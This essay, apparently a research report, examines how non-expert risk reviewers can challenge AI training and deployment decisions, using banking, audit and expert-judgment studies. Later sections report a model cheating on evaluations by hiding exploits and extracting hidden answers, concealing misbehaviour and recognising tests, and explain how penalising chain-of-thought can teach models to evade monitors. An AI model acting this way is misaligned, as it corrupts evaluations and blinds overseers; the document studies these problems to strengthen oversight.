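The third weakness only partly fits Société Générale. Arndorfer and Minto wrote that none of the control functions challenged Kerviel's replies "sufficiently forcefully". That describes a lack of persistence, which even skilled staff can have. The second weakness explains some of the same behaviour, since market risk staff attributed his limit breaches to computer problems and then relied on him and his managers to resolve them.

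The paper also has thin evidence. It analyses well-known failures, relying heavily on reports that Société Générale and UBS wrote about themselves, and does not measure how common any of the four weaknesses was. As a remedy, it proposes treating external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line. They might well be independent, but they would often know even less than the second line about a complex model.

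### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

Model validation, which requires expertise, was an issue in JPMorgan Chase's 2012 losses. The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested its surplus deposits, lost about $6 billion on derivatives in what the press called the "London Whale" affair. Before the losses came to light, the bank's model reviewers had approved a new model for measuring the risk of the CIO's trades.

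Changing the risk model can matter as much as changing the trades. In a hypothetical case, a unit has a value-at-risk limit of $100 million, and its old model puts its risk at $110 million, so it has to reduce its positions. If a new model puts the risk of the same positions at $60 million, the unit can add to them instead. Traders therefore gain from a model that gives a low estimate, whether or not the estimate is right.

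A reviewer without much mathematics can still ask why the risk estimate fell when the positions stayed the same, and she can ask for both models to run side by side until she gets an answer. Judging the answer is much harder, because only someone who understands the mathematics and the market can tell whether the old model exaggerated the risk, as the developer may claim. Expertise would therefore help a reviewer more with a risk model than with Kerviel's trades, where a document or a phone call would have settled the question.

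JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the Chief Investment Office's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter of 2012 poor, and found that scrutiny of the unit had not developed as it should have. These were the first conclusions of an internal review that had interviewed staff, including risk staff, and examined emails, trade histories and risk measures. The first quarter of 2012 ended less than a year after US regulators issued their guidance on effective challenge.

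The task force's final report, in January 2013, added that the unit had failed to escalate the problem to the bank's senior management and board. The unit's finance chief had only a secondary, or "dotted line", reporting relationship to the bank's finance chief. The task force also thought that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could have done more to test what he was told, and that he too had deferred too readily, although he had more authority than any risk officer. Authority does little for a reviewer who accepts the first explanation, and better reviewers would not have changed the result if their objections had stayed inside the unit.

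On 14 January 2013 JPMorgan Chase agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC, formally committing to correct problems. It told investors that many of the required actions were consistent with what its task force and a board committee had recommended.

### What two failures can prove

Much of the evidence in both cases comes from the banks themselves. Société Générale had an interest in finding that its staff had followed procedures and that Kerviel's managers had known nothing. At JPMorgan, management reviewed itself. In *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, Gandel (2013) pointed out that the task force described its views on Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached", and the headline called the review an "inside job". The emails and trade records that the banks published are more reliable than their judgments about who was to blame.

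The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Banks publish long reports when challenge fails and they lose billions, but nobody writes a report when a risk officer persuades a trader to halve a position and nothing happens. So the two cases can show how challenge breaks down, but not how often it does, or whether second lines with more expert staff fail less often. To find that out, researchers would need to compare banks with different kinds of reviewers, including banks where nothing went wrong.

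Hindsight also makes the alerts look clearer than they were. The count of 74 covers Kerviel alone. After the fraud, the inspectors searched the bank's other trading activities for the same techniques and warning signs and found no similar fraud, so any warning signs other traders had set off probably had innocent causes. If those traders had caused 5,000 such alerts in the same period, a number invented for illustration, only about one alert in 70 would have concerned Kerviel, and a clerk who accepted a trader's explanation would nearly always have been right.

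The stronger signal was that many alerts, from many departments, concerned the same trader. Counting alerts by trader takes no knowledge of derivatives. But staff often kept an anomaly within their own team, and the inspectors found that the control departments did not compare their findings.

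## Do reviewers who know less still improve decisions?

Mortgage lending makes it possible to compare loans that a risk manager reviewed with loans that none did, which reports on single bank failures cannot do. A bank makes thousands of similar loans, sends only some of them to a risk manager, and finds out within a couple of years which borrowers have stopped paying. In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) estimated how much difference risk managers made at a major European bank, using 76,372 applications it received between February 2008 and September 2011.

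### A bank changes its rules

Loan officers at the bank entered each applicant's details into a system that produced a credit rating, with 1 as the best, and a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. If these figures were good enough, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. Otherwise a risk manager made the final decision. Until April 2009 risk managers saw only applications to borrow more than the home was worth. In May 2009 the bank also required them to review applicants rated 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100% of the home's value, and a small group rated 8 who wanted to borrow somewhat less.

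The default rates in the table are for loans of 90% to 100% of the home's value and come from the slides of a talk Berg gave in Chicago in May 2014. A loan counted as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 days behind or the bank thought repayment unlikely.

| Rating | Default rate before May 2009 | Default rate from May 2009 | Who decided from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | Loan officer |
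| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Risk manager |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Risk manager |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Risk manager |

Defaults fell at every rating as the economy improved, but they fell much further where risk managers had taken over. Before the change, borrowers rated 6 defaulted more often than those rated 5. Afterward they defaulted less often than those rated 5, although they still looked worse on paper.

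Berg compared newly reviewed loans with loans whose treatment had stayed the same, and found that review cut the odds of default by almost 60%. He also compared loans on either side of the line between ratings 5 and 6, and found that review cut the default rate by about two-thirds, or 2.8 percentage points from 4.36%. The journal article, Berg (2015), also reports a reduction of more than 50%.

Loan officers could have distorted the second comparison. An officer who feared a rejection could change the income entered for an applicant until the rating improved. If officers did this mainly for bad loans, more of those loans would end up on the unreviewed side of the line, and the risk managers would look more effective than they were. The system had kept the original entries, so Berg sorted the loans again by those. The estimated effect fell from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and the statistical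 evidence for it became noticeably weaker. He also had to rely on the bank staff's assurance that the bank used the line only to decide who reviewed a loan and not, for example, to set interest rates.

### What the risk managers knew

Loan officers earned more if they lent more. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and if too many loans defaulted, people at the bank blamed them rather than the loan officers. Berg thinks this difference explains his result. In his slides, he compares the risk manager to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood and "doesn't know more, but different incentives".

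The risk managers probably knew slightly less than the loan officer about any particular borrower. They all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They received the same documents as the loan officer, such as the income statement and the home appraisal, and could question the loan officer by phone or email. They knew what the loan officer had learned in conversation only if the loan officer told them.

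They rejected one application for an old house that clearly needed refurbishment. The applicants had not budgeted for the work, could not have afforded it on their income, and gave no sign that they could do it themselves. A loan officer could also see this but had a reason to overlook it.

Berg's evidence that expertise did not matter is weaker. He reasoned that if risk managers helped because they were more experienced, they would help most where the loan officer was inexperienced. He split the loan officers by how many applications they had handled in the past year and found no difference in how much risk managers helped each half. But the margin of error is wide enough that he could have missed a large difference, and he did not measure the risk managers' experience. Each risk manager handled the difficult applications from several branches, so they may have seen more doubtful loans than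 any loan officer had. The study therefore provides good evidence about reviewers who know roughly as much as the people they review, but little evidence about reviewers who cannot follow the documents.

The risk managers also had a veto, so nearly every flaw they saw and raised changed the decision. They used the veto sparingly and accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed.

Suppose, in round numbers close to Berg's, that 5 in every 100 loans would default without review. Risk managers accept 80 of the 100 applications, and the default rate among these is half as high, at 2.5%, so 2 of them default. If the whole improvement came from the rejections, the 20 rejected applications contained the other 3 bad loans and 17 sound ones. The risk managers therefore rejected nearly six sound loans for each bad one, about the same ratio as the weak expert in the earlier example. Berg nevertheless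 estimated that the rejected loans would have lost money as a group, because the bank's margin on a sound loan was only about 1% a year.

However, rejections may not be the whole explanation. The devil's advocate rarely blocked a candidate, and Berg suggests that the prospect of facing one was enough to improve behaviour. Loan officers who expected questions may have prepared better applications or dropped the worst ones. If so, the bank gave up fewer sound loans than the example implies.

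Review can also make the first line behave worse. Berg cites a study by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to risk controls by exaggerating their subjective assessments of borrowers. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* reports that loan officers also widely manipulated supposedly hard data such as income, and that weaker performers did so more towards the end of the year. The risk managers Berg studied reduced defaults despite any such behaviour, but they could check what the loan officer had entered against an income statement. A reviewer who gets all her evidence from the first line, with no documents to check it against, is in a weaker position.

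### The standing of risk staff at US banks

Berg studied one kind of decision at one bank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared 72 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength of each company's risk function every year from 1994 to 2009 on a six-part index. Four parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether an independent member of the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

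They measured risk as the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the whole sample. When a company's index was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation, this figure was 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical method. For an average company, that means a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Companies with a strong risk function in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

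It is hard to say whether the risk function caused any of this, since a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its chief risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for that explanation. The companies that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other companies did, although a bad shock might be expected to prompt this. The association held when they compared each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of a fixed attitude to risk, but not that of a new chief executive who cut risk and promoted the risk officer in the same year. Further tests persuaded them that such changes could not explain the whole association, but they wrote that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

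Some of the other results were fragile. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that companies with strong risk functions had traded fewer derivatives and held fewer risky mortgage securities during the crisis. In the 2012 version, once they allowed for possible differences between the largest companies and the rest, neither result was statistically significant.

The bigger limitation for a company choosing its reviewers is that the index does not measure what risk staff know. A bank with a well-paid chief risk officer could score highly even if the risk staff could not validate a model. The study offers some support for influence, the third condition in the bank guidance, but does not test competence. More oversight may not always lower risk, either. Banks that gain confidence from a risk committee and a chief risk officer may take more risk, according to *Causal impact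 of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

### Auditors and other people's estimates

Auditors are in a position closer to that of a risk officer in an AI company. They are mostly generalists who must judge estimates that managers produced with complex models, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they judge such estimates.

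Audit standards allow several approaches, such as producing an independent estimate and comparing it with the managers' figure. The auditors overwhelmingly preferred to check the details of the managers' own estimate one at a time. Suppose a company values a factory at $50 million by assuming that its sales will grow by 8% a year. An auditor who works this way confirms that past sales match the accounts, that the interest rate comes from the cited source, and that the arithmetic is right. Each item passes, but she may never notice that the company's own budget, in another file, assumes that sales will fall. The auditors themselves described failures to spot such inconsistencies, among other problems.

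Griffith and her co-authors blamed standards and firm policies that emphasise checking the managers' model, and the way audit firms divide knowledge between auditors and valuation specialists, rather than lazy or dishonest auditors. Auditors had carried over a method that works for accounts with little uncertainty, such as a bank balance, to estimates where it works badly, and regulators' inspections reinforced the habit. Unlike the loan officers Berg studied, who could see the flaw and had a reason to ignore it, the auditors often wanted to be sceptical, but their procedures led them to accept the managers' way of framing the question.

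Generalist reviewers can be given expert help, but they may still dismiss problems that the experts find. *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* (Griffith and Hammersley, 2019) draws on interviews with 28 audit partners and managers and 14 valuation specialists. The specialists did much of the hardest work, but the auditors kept responsibility for the overall conclusion. As they finished an audit, the auditors sometimes edited the specialists' work, deleted parts they considered unnecessary, and dismissed issues the specialists had flagged. The specialists gave a similar account. Because the auditors lacked valuation knowledge, they could not always tell which issues mattered.

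In 2018 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, changed its standards to require more communication between auditors and valuation specialists. Griffith and Hammersley expected little improvement, because the new standards did not require auditors to learn about valuation or make specialists more responsible for the result. An AI company should expect the same difficulty if it lends a researcher to a risk officer who then writes the conclusion alone.

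Some evidence suggests that specialists help. Griffith and Hammersley cite two earlier studies in which auditors who used specialists were more likely to propose changes to a client's estimate. But auditors also tend to call in specialists for riskier estimates, which probably need more changes anyway, so the specialists may account for only part of the difference. Griffith and Hammersley also cite Norwegian interviews in which even the auditors' own specialists often struggled to follow valuations by the client's specialists. *How Valuation Specialists Influence Fair Value Measurements* reports that audit firms' valuation specialists also help managers prepare estimates, so they may share the assumptions they are supposed to question.

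Auditors can also improve without becoming experts. *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment designed to put auditors into a "deliberative" mindset, the open frame of mind of someone still weighing a decision rather than planning how to carry it out. This made them better at identifying unreasonable estimates. The premise was that auditors need to think more broadly and bring in information from several sources, which people who check a model line by line fail to do. An experiment cannot show whether auditors would keep this up through months of deadlines, and they would still need to know enough to recognise an unreasonable estimate when they see the evidence.

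The interview studies are limited because they record what a few dozen people said about their own work, not how often the estimates were wrong, and because Griffith and Hammersley worked on all three main studies. The studies' account of piecemeal checking is still persuasive, partly because the auditors were describing a weakness in their own profession.

### The three lines model as a whole

All this research concerns parts of a second line, or something resembling one. In 2022, Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk and found none. The nearest evidence concerned internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark found that those that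 followed first- and second-line practices more closely performed better financially, but a company can be profitable and still do great harm.

Schuett suggested that the evidence is scarce partly because nobody can run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and partly because each company implements the model differently. The model's popularity also makes comparisons harder. In a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of financial institutions said they had adopted it, which left few institutions without it for comparison.

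Adoption may also change less than it appears to. For *Blurred lines*, Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor interviewed nine first-line and ten second-line staff in financial services. Many first-line staff said that they had managed risk in the same way before the model was introduced, and that only the labels were new. Interviewees described gaps in knowledge and power between the two lines, with some of the first line's power coming from its reputation for bringing in the revenue. However, many also said that their organisations gave risk managers' views equal weight and that ignoring them had consequences. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common either situation is.

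Schuett treated past scandals as only weak evidence against the model, since the companies involved may have implemented it badly. Schuett also treated the model's popularity as weak evidence in its favour, since companies may have kept it out of habit.

### From loans and audits to frontier AI

Schuett doubted that findings from other industries would fully apply to AI companies, because AI companies focus unusually heavily on research and their products create a broader range of risks. The mortgage study's findings in particular depend on conditions that an AI company cannot reproduce for its most important decisions.

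One obstacle to measuring whether review helps is the small number of decisions. Suppose that 5% of an AI company's major training and deployment decisions would go badly wrong without second-line review, and 2.5% with it, as in the mortgage example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 900 decisions with review and 900 without. A company that made 20 such decisions a year would take 90 years to make that many. If the harm were much rarer than 5%, as one would hope for a mass-casualty attack, it would take far longer.

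The bank also learned from its mistakes, because it knew within two years whether a borrower had defaulted and could adjust its rules, as it did in May 2009. A reviewer in an AI company who objects to a release may never find out whether she was right. If the company delays the release and nothing happens, the delay may have prevented a disaster or been unnecessary. Companies get better feedback on capability, because users and outside testers often discover after a release that a model can do more than its developers thought. So a company can learn whether its elicitation was too weak, even if it learns little about its judgments of severe harm.

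The audit studies apply better in one respect, because auditors also review uncertain estimates made by people who know the model better than they do. But auditors have professional qualifications, detailed standards, and regulators who inspect their work. If they still tend to check managers' figures piece by piece, risk staff in an AI company, with newer methods and fewer rules, will probably do so too. For example, a risk officer reviewing OpenAI's tests of Astra could confirm that the researchers ran every evaluation on the list, that each score matches the logs, and that the right people signed, without ever asking whether the tests together support releasing the model.

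This makes it risky to copy the auditors' procedures without their alternative estimates. But producing an independent estimate takes more expertise than checking someone else's, and an AI company starts with a shortage of that expertise.

Berg's result about incentives should carry over more easily than his result about size. Researchers who have spent a year on a model want to release it, much as loan officers want to lend, and a reviewer with no stake in the release is more likely to mention a problem that everyone can see. This supports giving risk staff a veto, or something close to it, even before they have much technical skill. The argument is weaker for problems that only a researcher would recognise.

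The tolerable number of false alarms also differs between lending and AI. The bank could turn away 17 sound borrowers to avoid 3 bad ones because each loan was small and a default cost far more than a sound loan earned. If a missed flaw in an AI model could lead to deaths, even more false alarms per flaw caught might be acceptable. But a delayed model costs its developer far more than a lost mortgage costs a bank.

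AI companies do make some decisions that resemble mortgage approvals. Engineers presumably ask many times a month to connect a training workload to an outside service or to give an internal agent access to more data. A monitoring system can record within days whether something went wrong, and a company could require a risk officer's approval for requests above a set risk score. If it kept the original scores, as Berg's bank did, it could compare incidents among requests just above and just below the threshold. It could also randomly assign requests above the threshold to reviewers with and without research experience, and so directly measure the effect of reviewers' expertise, which the mortgage study could only infer.

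## What can a reviewer without research experience check in a training or deployment decision?

Until an AI company runs such an experiment, its risk officers have to decide for themselves which questions are worth asking. Philosophers have studied a general version of this problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a layperson, such as a juror who hears two specialists contradict each other, can have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert.

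Goldman called a statement esoteric if a layperson cannot check it and exoteric if she can. For a risk officer, "This change to training will not teach the model to hide its mistakes" is esoteric, while "We tested the model on 3 August" is exoteric because she can look up the date. An esoteric statement can also become exoteric with time. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

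### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman listed five things that can help a layperson choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests, and their track records. Most of these are less useful when the experts are colleagues who want the same model to succeed.

A layperson can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because she can't check the premises or tell whether they support the conclusion. But she can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warned against reading much into quick, smooth answers, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. In an AI company there may be no second expert to compare, because the people who could object to the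 research lead's case for a release may work for him. A risk officer can ask for a named researcher to argue the other side, then write down each objection and check whether it was answered.

Agreement among researchers can be misleading. Goldman used probability theory to show that the weight of a second expert's agreement depends on a ratio:

*chance that the second expert agrees when the first is right ÷ chance that the second expert agrees when the first is wrong*

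In an invented example, a risk officer thinks a safeguard is equally likely to work or not. The research lead would endorse it 90% of the time if it works and 30% of the time if it doesn't, so his endorsement should raise her confidence from 50% to 75%. If an equally reliable colleague tests the safeguard separately and also endorses it, her confidence should rise to 90%. But if the colleague would go along with the lead 80% of the time whether or not the lead is right, the colleague's agreement adds no evidence, and her confidence should stay at 75% however many such colleagues agree.

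The risk officer should ask each researcher how they reached their view. According to Goldman, a second opinion counts if the second expert ran their own experiment, or went through the first expert's reasons and looked for objections the first had missed. Colleagues who have only read the same slides don't meet either condition.

Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials do little to distinguish between members of a frontier research team, who probably all have impressive ones. There is also no established qualification for judging whether a frontier model is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommended creating an accreditation programme for outside auditors of AI companies.

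Researchers' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding. But researchers working on the same release largely share an interest in it. Goldman thought that a bias shared by a whole research group was especially hard for outsiders to detect, and that such groups may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to win funding. Smaller differences in interest can still help a risk officer. For example, a researcher whose project is waiting for computing power has less reason to defend a training run that is using it.

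Goldman suggested that track records may be the layperson's best evidence, because they consist of statements that a layperson could not evaluate when the expert made them but can evaluate now. A reviewer can also use them to judge colleagues who share a stake in the outcome, since wanting a model to succeed does not make a past prediction come true. However, a researcher can build an excellent record by predicting only the obvious, and it can take some expertise to judge how difficult a prediction was.

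### Checks that need no research experience

Some of the open problems that Ziosi and colleagues list are failures to do what experts already agree should be done. A reviewer without research experience can help most with these, because she can check them mainly with documents, dates and arithmetic.

A reviewer without research experience can check whether the company set its thresholds before it saw the results. Suppose a score of 20% on a hacking test should trigger extra safeguards. The model scores 24%, and the research team then says that several tasks were too easy and that 30% would be a better threshold. The team may be right, but the reviewer can find the dated document with the original threshold and ask whether anyone would have looked for easy tasks if the model had scored 16%.

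A reviewer can also check that the company tested the model it plans to release. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, and they may test several versions. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the final version and to a version OpenAI called "railfree". The reviewer should know which version produced each score in a report and what has changed since. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it, or as users change their behaviour. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. A researcher has to judge whether a particular change matters, but a risk officer can insist on a new test unless someone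 shows that the change doesn't matter.

A careful outsider can also investigate gaps between tests and real use. Established safety standards start from a system's intended use, likely users and operating environment. The reviewer can compare these with the test conditions. If the model had one hour and no internet access in the test, but customers will let it work for eight hours with a web browser, the result may not apply to customers' use. The comparison also covers use inside the company, since Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without reaching outside users.

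Test results often don't account for repeated tries. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in its jailbreak tests. If every try were independent, a person who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because a model that refuses a request once may well refuse it again, or higher if the person learns from each refusal. The reviewer doesn't have to work this out herself and can ask the team to measure what happens when the same person keeps trying.

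Finally, she can compare past predictions with outcomes. Before each major test, she could ask the researchers for a range that they are 80% sure will contain the score. If six of the next ten scores fall inside their ranges, that is unremarkable, because well-calibrated researchers would do that badly about 12% of the time. If only four do, the researchers are almost certainly overconfident, because well-calibrated researchers would do that badly less than 1% of the time. She can check predictions about capabilities and safeguard failure rates this way, but not predictions about severe harms that have never happened.

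### No successes in 20 attempts

Sample size is worth checking because the arithmetic is simple and people often get it wrong. Suppose a research team reports that a model failed in all 20 of its attempts to break into a test network. This doesn't show that the model can't do it. A model with a true success rate of 13.9% would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the 20 failures rule out only success rates above 13.9%.

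The calculation finds the success rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have a probability of 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Ruling out a success rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 attempts without a success. When there are no successes in about 20 or more attempts, a reviewer can estimate the highest plausible rate in her head by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. OpenAI found that Astra never attacked the surrounding security infrastructure in its honeypot tests. That result would rule out rates above 13.9% after 20 tests, and above 0.5% after 600.

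The reviewer also needs to decide which success rate matters. An attacker who can make 100 attempts at a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so ruling out a rate above 5% may not be enough. The number of attempts can also overstate the evidence. If a team made five attempts at each of four tasks, and the model tends to either always solve a task or never solve it, the 20 attempts provide little more evidence than one attempt at each task would.

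All of this applies only to the model as the team tested it. If the prompts were poor or tools were missing, even 299 failures may show only that the test was bad.

### What she will probably miss

Weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, is the most important problem for a reviewer without research experience to catch. The records of a weak test look much like those of a strong one, with the same number of attempts and the same kinds of logs and signatures. She can ask how many hours the team spent improving the prompts and tools, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If it was, they stopped too early to know the model's limit. If it had levelled off, the model may have reached its limit, or the team may have run out of good ideas.

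A reviewer without research experience may also fail to notice that a model saw the answers to a test during training. This usually makes the model look more capable than it is, so in a test for dangerous skills it leads to excessive caution. The error is more dangerous in a safety test, because a model that has practised refusing the exact requests in the test will score well and may still comply with slightly different ones. The reviewer can check whether the test is older than the training data, but finding paraphrased copies of the questions in that data requires specialist skills.

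Models can sometimes recognise tests. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the reviewer will see a good result in the report and have no reason to doubt it. She could ask whether anyone searched the model's reasoning for signs of this, but she would need a researcher to interpret the findings.

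The reviewer can catch some faulty scoring by reading a random sample of 20 transcripts and checking whether she agrees with the scores, at least when the task is in plain English. Programming tasks are much harder to check. In one of METR's tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would determine its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A lawyer reading the log might mistake either for ordinary programming.

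The side effects of training choices are probably the hardest to see, because they can look like improvements. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the chain of thought, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If researchers penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it. The monitors will raise fewer alarms in both cases, so a risk officer who tracks the number of alarms will see an apparent improvement even if the model still cheats.

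METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. Sol's bad behaviour included cheating and concealing misbehaviour, but METR took some comfort from the fact that it was fairly overt, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. A reviewer without research experience would almost certainly draw the opposite conclusion from a falling incident count. The reviewer can learn to ask whether any training reward depended on the model's reasoning, but researchers can also put training pressure on that reasoning indirectly and unintentionally.

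### Three figures for one model

A reviewer also needs no research experience to ask how METR scored cheating in its evaluation of Sol, and the question exposes a hidden assumption. METR wanted to estimate Sol's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup, so the estimate depended on how it scored the cheating.

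| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in four and cheats in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%, and the model appears to have a time horizon of more than 20 hours. If the team leaves out the three attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 43% (three of seven), based on less data. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks by leaving out such attempts, which helps explain the very wide interval for the 71-hour estimate.

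A risk officer who received a report with only the first figure would think that Sol was, as Transformer put it, about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. She could find the problem by asking, "How did you score the attempts in which the model broke the rules, and what would the result be if you had scored them differently?" She could ask the same about crashed runs, tasks the team removed from the test, and answers the graders disagreed about. If the result changes a lot, the headline figure depends on how the team handled these cases as well as on the model.

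She would still need help deciding what to do next. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if it could not cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding hidden source code is a skill that might worry someone in charge of security. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. A layperson could follow that reasoning but would struggle to judge whether it justified the conclusion.

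The reviewer also needs someone to report all three figures. METR published them, although OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Researchers who report internally have less reason than METR to volunteer an awkward alternative figure. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's choices. A risk officer without research experience can't do that, so the best she can do instead is make the researchers show her how their choices changed the results.

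### Why training decisions are harder to question

Most of these checks work better for deployment decisions than for training decisions. Before a deployment, the reviewer can check that the test results are for the version being deployed, count the test attempts and compare the test conditions with the product. Before a training run, there is no finished model to check, and no document can confirm that the new model will behave like smaller or earlier ones.

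A deployment has a date and usually someone who signs off on it, whereas training involves a long series of smaller choices. Researchers decide which tasks to include, how to score them, which mistakes to penalise and when to change any of this. A risk officer couldn't review every change, and knowing which ones deserve review takes research expertise. The effects may also appear late. If researchers change the scoring in March and the model starts to hide its mistakes in June, they will have changed many other things in between, so the cause may be hard to identify.

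Outside scrutiny also tends to come at the wrong time. METR writes that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't establish whether models have merely learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. A company's own risk staff can get that access more easily than METR can, but they may not know how to use it.

The pressure to approve also differs between training and deployment. A company that delays a deployment loses sales and may fall behind a competitor. Stopping a training run may leave expensive computers idle, so a reviewer who wants time to think is visibly costing the company money. But a pause in training disappoints no customers, and the company can resume from a saved copy of the model.

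A reviewer can make a training decision easier to question by asking the researchers to restate specialist claims in a form that outsiders can check. Before the run starts, she could ask the research lead to write down what he expects to see at several points during training and which results would make him stop. If he predicts that the model will break the rules in fewer than 2% of its attempts and the figure at the third point is 5%, she can insist on a pause without knowing why it is higher. She can also have someone try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the run, instead of accepting an assurance that it is impossible.

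Checking a researcher's predictions against the results is useful only if the researcher predicts quantities that matter and gives ranges narrow enough to be wrong. If rule-breaking is usually far below 30%, a prediction that it will stay below 30% gives the reviewer little to check. The reviewer could ask for the figures from the last three runs to see what an ordinary result looks like.

### What lay judges learn from opposing experts

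Goldman's juror at least hears both sides. Several experiments have tested how much this helps, because some AI researchers hope that people will be able to supervise very capable AI systems by listening to two of them argue. In these experiments, called debates, two AI models defend opposite answers to a question, and a person without the relevant knowledge decides which is right. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Consultancy roughly resembles a risk officer's meeting with a research lead, though the lead usually believes what he says.

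In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. A tool marked the debaters' quotations as verified if they matched the text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong opinions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

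| Experiment | Accuracy with one expert | Accuracy with two opposing experts |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78%, compared with 60% without help | 88%, compared with 60% without help |
| Rahman and colleagues | Fell by 1.3% | Rose by 6.9%, to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Opposing experts did better than a single expert in all three experiments, but the newer results are much weaker than the 88% accuracy reported in 2024. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants in five conditions, and with about 100 people in each, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The judges who heard a debate also started ten points lower than those who heard a single expert, so they had more room to improve.

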